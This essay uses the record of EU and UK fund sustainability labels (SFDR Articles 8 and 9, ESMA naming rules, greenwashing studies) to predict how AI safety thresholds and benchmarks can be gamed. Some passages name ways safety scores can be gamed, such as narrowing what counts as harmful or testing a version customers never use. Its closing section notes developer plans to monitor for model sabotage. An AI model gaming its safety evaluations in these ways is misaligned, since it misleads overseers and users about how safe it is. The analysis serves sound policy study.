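# Sustainability labels on investment funds and what their record predicts for AI safety certification thresholds

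## Labels, thresholds and how they can be gamed

A sustainability label is a word, grade or badge that presents an investment fund as good for the environment or for society. Since 2021, regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have tried to keep such labels off funds that do not deserve them, often by requiring a minimum percentage of a fund's money to be in qualifying investments. Rules for artificial intelligence have also started to rely on numbers. Lawmakers use the amount of computing used to develop a model to decide which developers owe extra duties. Developers promise new safeguards when their models reach specified levels of dangerous ability, and testing bodies grade chatbots by how often they give harmful answers. The fund rules have a longer record, and researchers have measured how managers responded to them, so funds are a reasonable place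 to study how people behave when a label they want depends on a number.

### Funds, managers and the value of a label

A fund pools money from many investors and uses it to buy a portfolio of shares, bonds or other assets. According to *Mutual Funds*, a public guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, each investor owns a part of the portfolio and takes that part of its gains and losses. The fund manager, normally a company, decides what to buy and sell. Investors pay for this indirectly, because the fund deducts its costs before it values their shares. Managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so a fund that doubles in size brings in roughly twice the fees.

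Fund managers watch fund flows, the money that investors put into or take out of a fund, and labels affect those flows. In 2016 the research firm Morningstar began to grade the sustainability of US funds on a scale of one to five. According to an account on Oxford Law Blogs (2018), the grades contained no new information but made public information easy to read. Hartzmark and Sussman, in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019), estimated that low grades led to net withdrawals of more than $12 billion and high grades to net inflows of more than $24 billion.

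Adding a sustainability term to a fund's name can be enough to attract money. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, studied 1,554 cases between 2016 and 2024 in which a manager added a term such as "green", "sustainable" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) to a fund's name. ESMA's *Fund names* (2025) estimates the extra inflow over the first year at 8.9% of the fund's assets. The estimate controls for the portfolio's carbon intensity and ESG rating, so greener holdings do not explain it, though a marketing campaign launched alongside the new name might explain some of it. Environmental words, including "ESG", accounted for most of the effect, with a gain of 16%. Words built on "sustainable" had no consistent effect.

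The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sustainable investing* (2021) found a different result for words. In its experiment, 1,530 people chose between pairs of invented funds, and green pictures and descriptions made no significant difference. Medals that looked like impartial grades did have an effect. Bronze raised the likelihood of choosing a fund by 9%, and silver and gold raised it by 13%. Because no real money was involved, ESMA's figures for real flows probably deserve more weight on the effect of names. The medal result is still a warning for thresholds, because people trusted what looked objective, and a percentage backed by a regulator looks very objective.

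### What a buyer can check

Most investors cannot easily check whether a label is true. US funds report their holdings to the regulator every month, but the public sees only the holdings at the end of each fiscal quarter. Andrikogiannopoulou, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Do Mutual Funds Dress their Greens?*, compared the returns of those disclosed portfolios with the returns US equity funds actually earned between January 2016 and June 2020. For about 15% of funds, the gap suggested that the portfolio was greener on the reporting day than in the weeks around it. Investors put about as much money into these funds as into funds that were green all along.

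Professional investors seem better than private individuals at identifying real ESG claims. *Defining Greenwashing* (Dumitrescu, Gil-Bazo and Zhou, 2022) concludes that investors, especially institutions such as pension funds, appear to recognise the funds whose claims are real. An earlier version of the paper, *Defining greenwashing* (2022), stated more plainly that private individuals in its data did not tell real claims from false ones.

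Reading the documents does little to help. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes long awaited rules and guidance on anti-greenwashing and sustainability* reports the FCA's concern that firms use "ESG", "responsible", "green" and "sustainable" loosely and interchangeably. Gehrig and Moreno (2023) add in *An Exploration of Greenwashing Risks in Investment Fund Disclosures* that confusing disclosures can make a fund look dishonest even when its manager has told the truth.

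A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patient records is in an even worse position than a fund investor. The seller has a strong incentive to call the system safe, and the hospital has nothing like a quarterly list of holdings to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the building, testing and safeguarding of the most capable systems as largely opaque to outsiders. They consider some of this secrecy legitimate, and say that much of the hidden information takes an expert to interpret. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that give assessors more access can substantially influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. The product also changes after the sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep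 adjusting the model and the software around it.

### Scope thresholds, pass marks and duties without a number

A threshold is a number that decides whether a label, a duty or a pass applies. There are two quite different kinds.

A scope threshold determines who falls under a rule. Under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has applied since March 2021, a fund company with more than 500 employees must publish a statement on the harm its investments do to people and the environment, while a smaller one may instead explain why it does not. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer then has additional duties. Neither threshold measures quality, since a company's investments are no more harmful because it has 501 employees rather than 499, and a very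 large model may turn out to be harmless.

A pass mark is a level that a product must reach to earn a label or certificate. ESMA's *Guidelines on funds' names using ESG or sustainability-related terms* (2024) require at least 80% of a fund's investments to serve the environmental or social aims that its manager has written into the strategy. The guidelines also add exclusions, which bar certain holdings outright. For example, a fund with "green" in its name may not own a tobacco grower, whatever else it holds. An AI equivalent is AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. A chatbot earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the test's rules.

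Many rules set no numerical threshold. SFDR requires the manager of a fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics, known as an Article 8 fund, to explain how the fund meets them, but sets no minimum amount. The UK rules in the FCA's *PS23/16* (2023) include a general requirement that sustainability claims be "fair, clear and not misleading". In California, a 2025 law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but sets no limit on the risk itself. Such rules leave the reader to judge whether what a fund or developer publishes is good enough, which the hospital and the small investor find hard.

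A company wants to stay below a scope threshold, which would bring it under a rule, and above a pass mark, which earns it a label. ESMA's guidelines on fund names allow managers to do either, because they apply only to funds with certain words in their names. A manager who cannot reach the 80% pass mark can remove the word from the fund's name.

### Goodhart's law in a fund of 100 euros

Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect trouble with labels and thresholds. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had targeted monetary statistics that tracked inflation and the link with inflation had mostly broken down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the familiar wording to Strathern in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It adds that deep learning is an unusually pure case, since training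 a model consists of optimising a measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that an AI test score is informative only while it moves together with the ability behind it, and that developers weaken that link when they train on the test questions, report selectively or tune a model to please its raters.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not extremely rare, selecting for the highest score tends to find cases where the gap is large, and the goal may suffer.

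An invented fund, Sustainable Europe, has 100 euros invested. Its manager counts a holding as qualifying if the company earns most of its revenue from low-carbon business. Sixty euros are in qualifying companies, and the other 40 are in companies that don't qualify, including an oil producer. A new rule reserves the word "sustainable" for funds with at least 80% in qualifying holdings. The manager has four ways to comply.

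The obvious way to meet the threshold is to change the holdings by selling 20 euros of oil shares and buying 20 euros of shares in a railway. This brings the fund to 80, and its investors now own something different.

The manager can instead change the definition. Suppose a company now qualifies if it has published a climate target. Of the 60 low-carbon euros, 50 pass, and the other 10 are in a small turbine-repair firm that has not published a target. Of the 40 remaining euros, 30 pass, including those in the oil producer. The fund now reports 80% without having traded anything. If the manager then sells the repair firm and puts the 10 euros into more oil shares, the reported figure rises to 90% while the low-carbon share falls from 60% to 50%, an example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. ESMA's guidelines leave room for this because they measure the 80% against the fund's own stated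 strategy, though the exclusions limit how far a manager can stretch the definition.

The manager can also game the threshold through timing, by buying 20 euros of railway shares two days before the quarter ends, reporting 80%, and selling them the morning after it ends. Over a 91-day quarter, this raises the average qualifying share only from 60% to about 60.4%, and the investors pay the trading costs. This practice is called window dressing, and ESMA tries to rule it out by applying the threshold throughout the fund's life. ESMA is lenient about accidental shortfalls, which it calls passive breaches and which managers must correct, but not about deliberate ones.

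A manager can also avoid a rule on sustainability terms in fund names by renaming the fund, for example to Europe Select, without changing its investments. Calling this cheating would be unfair, because it removes an untrue label, but a regulator who counted only breaches would record a complete success. In a sample of 924 funds whose managers told investors how they were responding to ESMA's guidelines, ESMA (2025) found that 600 changed their name and 530 changed their written investment policy, with some doing both. Some of the policy changes may not have affected investments either, because managers may have written down exclusions they already applied.

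Of the ways a fund can meet a label's threshold, only changing its holdings affects what investors own for more than a day or two at the end of the quarter. An AI developer that must keep harmful answers below some percentage has similar options. It can make the model safer, but it can also narrow the definition of harmful, submit for testing a version that customers never use, or sell the system under a description that falls outside the rule. No one can tell from the score alone which of these produced it.

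### Greenwashing, safety-washing and what anyone can measure

Greenwashing means overstating a product's environmental or social merit. The word goes back to Jay Westerveld. According to the FCA, he was a student in the 1980s when he saw a notice at a beach resort asking guests to reuse their towels to protect the coral reefs, even though the resort was building more bungalows on them.

Safety-washing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, means claiming more safety than a system or company has. Adam Scholl used the term as the title of a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Safetywashing*. Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing*, from January 2023, lists ways a company can do it, such as choosing whichever idea of safety suits it, or setting up a safety team, showing it to journalists and giving it little power. Vaintrob's main economic worry is that a firm that gets credit for talking about safety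 has less reason to pay for actual safety. The post suggests outside standards as a remedy but warns that people may game those too.

The main objection to comparing the two came in the replies to *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter agreed that companies would safety-wash, but argued that anyone can look at a firm's carbon emissions or treatment of animals, whereas nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that an AI company is doing it wrong. For example, the post treats talk of unbiased and inoffensive models as a possible diversion from safety, but someone might sincerely believe that making models harmless now is how to learn to make them harmless later. The commenter feared that, without an agreed measure, "safety-washing" would become a "bludgeon" against people with a different view of the problem. The person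 who replied accepted much of this, but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane food was as settled as the objection implied.

Research on AI tests gives the objection considerable support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. A study that shares Scholl's title, *Safetywashing* (2024), calls the field "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer could therefore present a model that is merely more capable as a safer one.

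Sustainability in funds is harder to define than the objection implies, however. ESMA notes that greenwashing has no single definition. Dumitrescu and colleagues had to write their own, under which a greenwasher is a fund that claims ESG goals but backs them neither with above-average holdings nor with frequent votes for ESG proposals. On that definition, 29% of US ESG funds were greenwashers between 2016 and 2022; the earlier version of the paper put the figure at 24%. Anyone can measure exactly how much a fund has invested in each company, but whether a company should count as sustainable depends on the definition, as the oil producer with a climate target shows.

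An auditor can check every holding in a fund's portfolio, but a safety test samples only a few thousand of the endless variety of requests a model can receive. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues, a high score on a fixed set of questions cannot show how the system will behave when conditions change, and agreement on what "harmful" means would not alter that. This problem mainly affects thresholds based on test scores. A developer can count training compute much as a fund manager counts euros, though compute measures the amount of arithmetic rather than the danger.

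## The EU's Article 8 and Article 9 funds

EU lawmakers wrote the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation to require explanations. Since March 2021, anyone who sells a fund in the EU has had to explain, under Article 6, how the manager handles sustainability risks or why it considers them irrelevant. Article 8 adds a duty to support environmental or social claims with an explanation, and Article 9 requires managers of funds with a sustainable investment objective to explain how they will meet it. The regulation contains no grades, but fund companies soon treated the article numbers as grades. The record since 2021 is fairly good evidence of what happens when companies classify their own products against a definition they also write.

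### From a duty to a grade

Managers classify their own funds, and Article 8 is easy to enter. In July 2021, the European Commission confirmed that Article 8 sets no minimum and explained that almost any public claim counts as promotion, including the fund's name, a factsheet or an advertisement (European Supervisory Authorities, *Consolidated questions and answers (Q&A) on the SFDR*, 2023). A manager who excludes tobacco companies and advertises this therefore runs an Article 8 fund, provided the companies in the fund follow good governance practices.

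Managers sought Article 8 status because the market treated it as a pass mark. As designed, Article 8 resembles a scope threshold without a number, which managers might be expected to avoid where they could. The Commission did little to discourage the market's reading. In the same answer, it ranked Article 8 below Article 9 in ambition and described both categories as key to giving investors access to products ambitious enough for them. The industry calls Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green."

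*The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2024 opinion in which the EU's financial regulators complained that marketing material had used Article 8 and Article 9 status as "quality labels" from the outset. Manuel Adamini, who advises Dutch pension funds, told the pensions magazine IPE (2023) that some managers had used the classification as a green label, which he said "smells of greenwashing". Hortense Bioy, Morningstar's head of sustainability research, warned investors against treating the article numbers as labels at all, according to Sustainable Investor's *SFDR Level 2 Fuelled Article 9 Downgrades* (2023).

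Managers had a commercial reason to classify funds under Article 9. In the third quarter of 2022, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2022), investors withdrew 62.1 billion euros from Article 6 funds and 28.7 billion from Article 8 funds, and put 12.6 billion into Article 9 funds. Managers could easily conclude from these figures that the Article 9 classification attracted money.

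### One portfolio at 0%, 30% and 100%

Article 9 looks much stricter. Apart from cash and hedging, the fund may hold only "sustainable investments", which must contribute to an environmental or social objective, do no significant harm to any such objective and be in well-governed companies. But the fund manager decides what counts as a contribution.

A fund might invest 100 euros equally in ten companies, each of which earns 30% of its revenue from green activity and passes the tests on harm and governance. A manager who counts by revenue credits 3 of the 10 euros in each company, so the fund is 30% sustainable. Another manager counts a company in full once more than 20% of its revenue is green, which makes the same fund 100% sustainable. If that threshold were 35%, the figure would be 0%.

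The two methods can also rank funds in opposite orders. Suppose a second fund holds three companies that are wholly green and seven that earn 10% of their revenue from green activity. By revenue, it is 37% sustainable, more than the first fund. With the 20% bar, it is only 30% sustainable, against 100% for the first. An investor comparing the percentages published by two managers who count differently could unknowingly pick the fund with less green business.

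A fund also gets no extra credit when its companies exceed the threshold. The first manager could replace all ten companies with others that earn 21% of their revenue from green activity, and the fund would still count as 100% sustainable, even though its figure by revenue would fall from 30% to 21%. An AI developer that combines the results of ten kinds of safety test into one figure has the same freedom, because averaging the scores can produce a very different figure from counting the tests passed.

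In April 2023 the European Commission left both methods open. It stated that the regulation does not prescribe how to determine an investment's contribution, that managers may measure contribution for a whole company or a single activity, and that there are no minimum requirements for contribution, harm or governance. Managers must make their own assessment and disclose their assumptions. The law firm HSF Kramer's *EU publishes Q&A on the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* (2023) lists revenue thresholds and proportional calculation among the methods managers may use. *European Commission answers ESAs questions*, from the law firm Elvinger Hoss, explains that an entire investment can count as sustainable without any minimum share of green revenue.

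One limit is that a company's plan to stop doing harm in future may not satisfy the harm test today. Hogan Lovells' *ESAs publish detailed Q&A on SFDR RTS* adds that a firm has to apply its chosen criteria in the same way across all its funds, though different firms can still use different criteria.

Managers' freedom to define sustainable investment seems to have mattered a great deal, because their figures were much lower under somebody else's definition. The EU also has a taxonomy, an official classification of environmentally sustainable activities, and funds report their alignment with it separately. Of the Article 8 and 9 funds that reported this figure in autumn 2022, 85% gave it as zero, according to Morningstar's review for that quarter, and only 2% of Article 9 funds aimed for more than 10%. By January 2023, almost two thirds of Article 9 funds planned to have more than 70% in sustainable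 investments as their own managers defined them. The gap is very wide, although the comparison is a little unfair because the taxonomy is narrower and managers who commit to a minimum have good reason to promise too little.

### 696 upgrades, then 307 downgrades

For more than a year after the categories took effect, funds that changed category almost always moved to a higher one. Morningstar (2022) found that 713 funds changed category in the second quarter of 2022, and 696 of them moved up, including 652 that went from Article 6 to Article 8. Morningstar attributed the pattern to commercial pressure to get as many funds as possible to at least Article 8. By then, Article 8 and 9 funds held more than half of all EU fund assets, up from a third a year earlier.

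Not all 696 upgrades were gaming, since some managers added binding rules or changed what the fund was for. Other changes look insubstantial. The largest fund to move up to Article 8 in the following quarter, BlackRock's €13.6 billion World Healthscience Fund, did so after BlackRock began applying its standard regional screens to it. That may well satisfy Article 8, and the upgrades mostly show how little the category required.

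All 16 funds downgraded in that second quarter moved from Article 9 to Article 8, and ten of them belonged to the Dutch manager NN Investment Partners. NN said new guidance from the Commission and the Dutch regulator had made clear that Article 9 funds may hold only sustainable investments. It said the reclassification reflected no change in how it invested.

In July 2021 the Commission wrote that the underlying assets of an Article 9 fund must qualify as sustainable investments, but many managers evidently read Article 9 more loosely. On 2 June 2022 the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's financial regulators, repeated the point in one paragraph of *Clarifications on the ESAs' draft RTS under SFDR* (2022), which says that funds with a sustainable objective "should only make sustainable investments". The clarification mattered more because stricter disclosure was about to begin. From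 1 January 2023, more detailed standards required managers to publish how much of a fund was in sustainable investments and what the rest was for, even if they had treated Article 9 as a general green label.

In October 2022, Morningstar found that just 26 Article 9 funds aimed to hold only sustainable investments, and that fewer than 5% aimed for 90% or more. Morningstar's *Article 8 Funds Shed Another €28.7bn* (2022) reported that AXA Investment Management had already moved 21 strategies down to Article 8 and planned to move 24 more. In the last quarter of 2022, managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8. Morningstar (2023) put their assets at 170 billion euros and reported another 99 billion euros of downgrades in January 2023. The two sums probably overlap, because Morningstar's full quarterly review, *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023), counted category changes up to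 15 January. That review put the downgraded assets at 175 billion euros, 40% of all the money in Article 9 funds.

A later edition of the same review, Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023), attributes about 350 downgrades over the two quarters to the regulators' clarification. Some managers conceded that their original choice had been a poor fit. Kempen, a Dutch firm that downgraded three broad funds, told IPE that in hindsight Article 9 is better suited to thematic funds with a narrow focus. Adamini and his clients cut ties with some managers who turned out to be less green than they had claimed.

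The downgrades are an imperfect measure of false claims, however, because many of them involved index funds, which copy a published list of companies. Many Article 9 index funds copied EU climate benchmarks, lists whose combined carbon footprint must be 30% or 50% below that of the wider market. A list can meet that condition and still include many companies that would not be considered sustainable individually. Managers therefore withdrew large numbers of these funds from Article 9, and index funds' share of Article 9 assets fell from 24% to 5%. In April 2023 the Commission announced that funds which passively follow such a benchmark are deemed to have sustainable investment as their objective, so managers who had given up the label in January could have kept it.

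The next edition, Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023), concluded that the wave was probably over and might even reverse. It also found that virtually all Article 9 funds now aimed to hold at least 70% in sustainable investments, whereas in January only 63% had planned to hold more than 70%. Only about a dozen funds had left the category between the two reviews, so departures explain little of the rise. Managers may have bought greener companies, or some funds may already have been at exactly 70%, but the Commission had also just confirmed that a manager could count an entire company as a sustainable investment.

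The 170 billion euros is best read as the amount held in funds that carried the top label but whose managers were unwilling to defend it on a strict reading. Some of those managers had overclaimed in 2021, and others were overcautious in 2022. The same portfolio could be classified under Article 8 or Article 9 depending on how its manager read two or three sentences from Brussels, which is a weakness of the label whichever reading was right.

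### What the labels did to flows

If investors reward the label, funds that classified themselves as Article 8 or 9 should have attracted money once the classification became public. Allcott and colleagues tested this with monthly data on 20,501 mutual funds and exchange-traded funds sold in Europe outside the UK, from February 2019 to December 2023. Their analysis of the regulation's launch used the 13,582 funds with a complete record. They measured flow as the growth in a fund's assets not due to investment returns. A fund that starts the month with 100 euros, earns 2% and ends with 105 euros has had an inflow of 3%.

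The study used difference-in-differences, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose monthly inflows rise from 0.5% to 0.7% of assets in Article 8 funds and from 0.2% to 0.4% in Article 6 funds. Article 8 funds attract more money in both periods, but inflows rise by 0.2 percentage points in both groups, so the estimated effect of the label is zero. The study compared the nine months before March 2021 with the nine months after, controlling for fund type, past returns and any general swing in the popularity of funds with a sustainability mandate.

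The estimate for Article 8 funds was an extra 0.04% of assets a month, and for Article 9 funds a loss of 0.06%. Neither differs reliably from zero. Given its uncertainty, the Article 9 estimate is consistent with a gain of at most about 0.3% a month, or a little over 3% a year, well below the 8.9% of assets that ESMA estimated for a fund that adds a sustainability term to its name. Investors apparently respond more to familiar words in a fund's name than to its classification under the regulation.

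The null result has exceptions. Article 8 equity funds show a small gain that is significant only at the 10% level. When Allcott and colleagues give large funds more weight, that gain becomes clearer, but Article 9 funds as a whole lose about 0.6% of assets a month relative to Article 6 funds. That loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label attracts money. The label also did not protect funds when sustainable investing became less popular. In the last quarter of 2023, investors withdrew 26.7 billion euros from Article 8 funds and 4.7 billion from Article 9 funds, according to Morningstar's *Article 8 Funds Suffered Their Highest Quarterly Outflows in Q4 2023*. It was the first quarterly outflow ever for Article 9 funds.

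Several earlier studies reached a different conclusion. Becker, Martin and Walter in 2022, Ferriani in 2023, Emiris, Harris and Koulischer in 2023, Spaans and colleagues in 2024, and Fabiani and colleagues in 2025 all found higher inflows to funds in higher SFDR categories, and in some cases greener portfolios. Allcott and colleagues also found that Article 9 funds attracted more money than Article 8 funds, and Article 8 funds more than Article 6 funds, after March 2021. But the order was the same before March 2021, when no investor could have known the categories. Researchers who look only at the months after the launch, as Emiris and colleagues did, will find the gap and may credit the label with it.

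That explanation works less well for the Becker, Ferriani and Fabiani studies, which used broadly the same design as Allcott and colleagues. Allcott and colleagues used a slightly longer window, estimated effects separately for Article 8 and Article 9 funds, and relied more on month-by-month charts that show whether the groups were already diverging. Their newer study has the better check on pre-existing trends, so its finding on flows is probably closer to the truth. A small positive effect, especially among equity funds, would fit both sets of results.

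If the label brought in little or no money, then it did not mislead investors on any significant scale, and managers who stretched to justify a higher category gained little. Many may still have tried. Morningstar described firms scrambling for Article 8, and the 2022 flow figures gave them reason to think the label would attract money. A manager may also have upgraded for fear of being the only firm in the market with an Article 6 fund, and when nearly everyone upgrades for that reason, no one gains an advantage.

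### What managers changed in the portfolios

The regulation could still have worked if it had pushed managers to buy greener companies. Allcott and colleagues checked each portfolio's greenhouse gas emissions relative to its companies' revenue, its environmental score from the data firm Refinitiv, and its Morningstar carbon risk score. They began their analysis in February 2019 to include any early changes managers made after the EU adopted the regulation that November.

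Every change the researchers found was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between funds. Emissions in Article 8 funds fell by about 8% relative to Article 6 funds. This is not trivial, but the decline seems to have begun before the EU adopted the regulation, and people in the industry told the researchers that these funds were cutting carbon anyway. Emissions in Article 9 funds did not change, and the environmental scores of Article 9 funds rose by less than one point, from the high sixties.

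Allcott and colleagues suggest that either there was not much greenwashing to correct, or the regulation failed to correct it. Their data on mandates give some support to the first interpretation, at least for Article 9. Just before the launch, 86% of the funds that would become Article 9 already had an explicit sustainability mandate, against 0.3% of those that would become Article 6. So at most about one in seven Article 9 funds claimed the top category without an existing commitment to sustainability. A fund's holdings might not match its mandate, but this is a much lower rate of opportunism than the later wave of downgrades alone would suggest.

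Most Article 8 ("light green") funds, by contrast, entered the category without a sustainability mandate. About 20% of all funds in the sample had a mandate, and Article 9 funds account for only about a quarter of those. Article 6 funds had practically none, so the rest must be in Article 8, which held 50% to 57% of funds at the launch. Roughly a quarter to a third of Article 8 funds therefore had a mandate. The others broke no rule, since Article 8 never required one, but an investor who read the article number as a grade would have been misled about most of the category.

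### When a fund changed category

Reclassifications are a second and in some ways better test, because funds switched at different times, so the result depends less on other events in March 2021. Allcott and colleagues compared funds that changed category once with funds that never did, from nine months before the switch to nine months after.

Flows showed no detectable change after funds moved up or down. Relative to other funds, monthly flows rose by an estimated 0.12% of assets for funds that moved down and 0.08% for funds that moved up, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The estimate for downgrades is rather imprecise, so a moderate loss remains possible, but there is no sign of large withdrawals from funds that had just given up the stricter label.

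Portfolios hardly changed either, except that emissions rose by about 6% in funds that went from Article 9 to Article 8, starting a few months before the switch. Those funds' environmental and carbon risk scores didn't change. Funds that moved up from Article 6 to Article 8 improved their carbon risk scores by just under 2%, and nothing else about them clearly changed. In most cases managers reclassified the fund without changing its portfolio, which fits what NN had said about its own funds.

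The researchers suggest that managers gave up the higher category because it brought legal risk and no extra money. That is plausible for 2022, when the risk had just gone up. If so, the downgrades are poor evidence that managers had become more honest. They dropped a claim once it became legally risky, and the funds mostly kept the same companies. The 6% rise in emissions may mean that some managers did use the less strict category to hold companies with higher emissions, though the increase is modest.

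### What investors understood

Investors may have ignored the categories because they don't care about sustainability, because they already knew which funds were green, or because they couldn't make sense of the numbers. To distinguish between these explanations, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in July 2024 with 1,465 people in eleven EU countries who already held investments. Each participant divided 1,000 euros among two Article 6 funds, one Article 8 fund and one Article 9 fund, without any information about sustainability. Each then made a second choice among four different funds, this time with extra information that depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. The researchers picked two participants at random and carried out one of each person's choices with real money.

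Showing participants the SFDR category in the format that the industry uses raised the share they put into Article 9 funds by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A format that the researchers designed, with orange, yellow and green marks and a short plain definition of each category, raised it by 10.1 points. Morningstar's rating of one to five globes, already familiar in the market, raised it by 2.8 points.

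The survey answers help explain why the standard format failed. Only 23.5% of participants had heard of the SFDR categories. When asked which kind of fund ranked as the most sustainable, 42% of those who answered chose Article 9. By comparison, 67.5% of those asked about the globes knew that five was the top score. The participants were young and 78% had a degree, so ordinary savers probably know less.

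The study may overstate the effect of the coloured format, because people who have just seen a green mark beside a fund, in a study plainly about sustainability, may follow it more readily than they would at home. The FCA's medals had a similar effect in its experiment. But if the effect is even half as large in practice, a clearer label would increase the reward for misclassifying a fund. The SFDR categories were hard to understand, which made them nearly useless to investors but also, unintentionally, of little value to greenwashers. Making a label clearer without tightening its definition would remove that protection. The Commission has since set out to replace both categories.

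### The study that found less greenwashing

Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2025), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, reached a more favourable conclusion, at least for Article 9. They studied 1,245 actively managed equity funds from 2016 to 2022 using their own greenwashing index, which is based on the idea that a fund greenwashes when it attracts investors' money with green promises without making its portfolio less carbon-intensive.

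The index starts with the fund's effort to decarbonise each quarter, calculated as its sales of shares minus its purchases, with both weighted towards the companies that contribute most to the portfolio's carbon intensity. This effort is then subtracted from the fund's inflow, after each is measured against its own recent average. The result, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the inflow that the effort does not justify.

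On this index, Article 9 funds fell by about 26 points relative to a control group of Article 6 and unclassified funds between the year before and the year after the EU published the regulation at the end of 2019. The gap grew to 34 points over two years and 44 over three. Article 8 funds fell by less than 2 points, which is not statistically significant. Article 9 funds improved because their managers moved money from companies with high emissions to companies with low emissions. A comparison with matched control funds gave nearly the same figures, and a placebo test on earlier years showed no effect.

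These results seem to contradict a study that found no change in emissions in Article 9 funds. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers took the labels from different dates. Allcott and colleagues classified each fund by the category it chose in March 2021. Abouarab and colleagues used the categories in the database on 28 January 2023, reasoning that most funds had settled on an appropriate one by then. The large wave of downgrades was nearly over by that date.

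Suppose 100 funds classify themselves as Article 9 in 2021. Sixty have been growing greener for reasons unrelated to the regulation, and the other 40, which have not, downgrade to Article 8 in late 2022. A researcher who looks up the labels in January 2023 finds 60 Article 9 funds, all with a record of improvement, and a set of Article 8 funds that now includes the 40 that did not improve. The regulation appears to have made Article 9 funds greener even if it changed no portfolio.

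The choice of event adds to the problem. Abouarab and colleagues date the effect from the last quarter of 2019, when the text became law, and their main comparison covers the following year, when no fund had a public category. Managers could have prepared early, but Allcott and colleagues also looked for changes after the announcement and found only small ones.

One weakness of the index is that it mixes what investors do with what managers do. When new money enters a fund and the manager buys more of every company in the same proportions, the index counts the purchases as negative effort and the inflow as unjustified. It rises for both reasons, although the fund is no dirtier. If the inflow slows, the index falls, although the fund is no cleaner. An Article 9 fund that was already low-carbon in 2019, with little left to sell, could score badly just because investors put more money into it.

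The control group is also odd. Of its 470 funds, 271 are domiciled in Australia or Switzerland, so the study partly compares European funds with funds in other markets during the first year of the pandemic. Allcott and colleagues compared funds on sale in the same European market and included bond and index funds as well as active equity funds.

Even so, in the more favourable study, the funds that remained in Article 9 at the start of 2023 were clearly cleaner than the Article 8 funds. Their carbon intensity over the period was about 306 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, against 489, and their managers had been selling their holdings in the dirtiest companies. On this reading, the fall in the index measures the category's improvement after the weaker funds left, which is what one would hope for from a requirement to publish a number. It is much weaker evidence that the regulation changed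 any given manager's behaviour.

The two studies mostly agree on Article 8. Abouarab and colleagues found no reliable fall in greenwashing among these funds, and Allcott and colleagues found small portfolio changes that had probably begun before the regulation. Article 8 funds held 52% of the assets in EU funds in mid-January 2023, after the downgrades, while Article 9 funds held 3.3%.

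## Capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Fund managers who classified their own products under SFDR used categories that lawmakers had written, whereas AI developers began with none. Since 2023, developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and describe what they will do once a model has them. These frameworks are based on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, defines these thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

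Fund managers had an incentive to put their funds in the top category, Article 9. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, to conclude that its model has not yet reached a capability threshold, because reaching one means extra work and possibly a delayed launch.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training and a higher one for models that could replace scarce world-class specialists. Another covers models that a company relies on so heavily that they could carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. The last covers models that automate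 research, though Anthropic currently assesses this only for AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plans and a more demanding list of what every leading developer should be able to show. Its plans for the research threshold include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publishing reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry list adds security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" that list unilaterally. The chief executive and a staff member designated as Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, only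 if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

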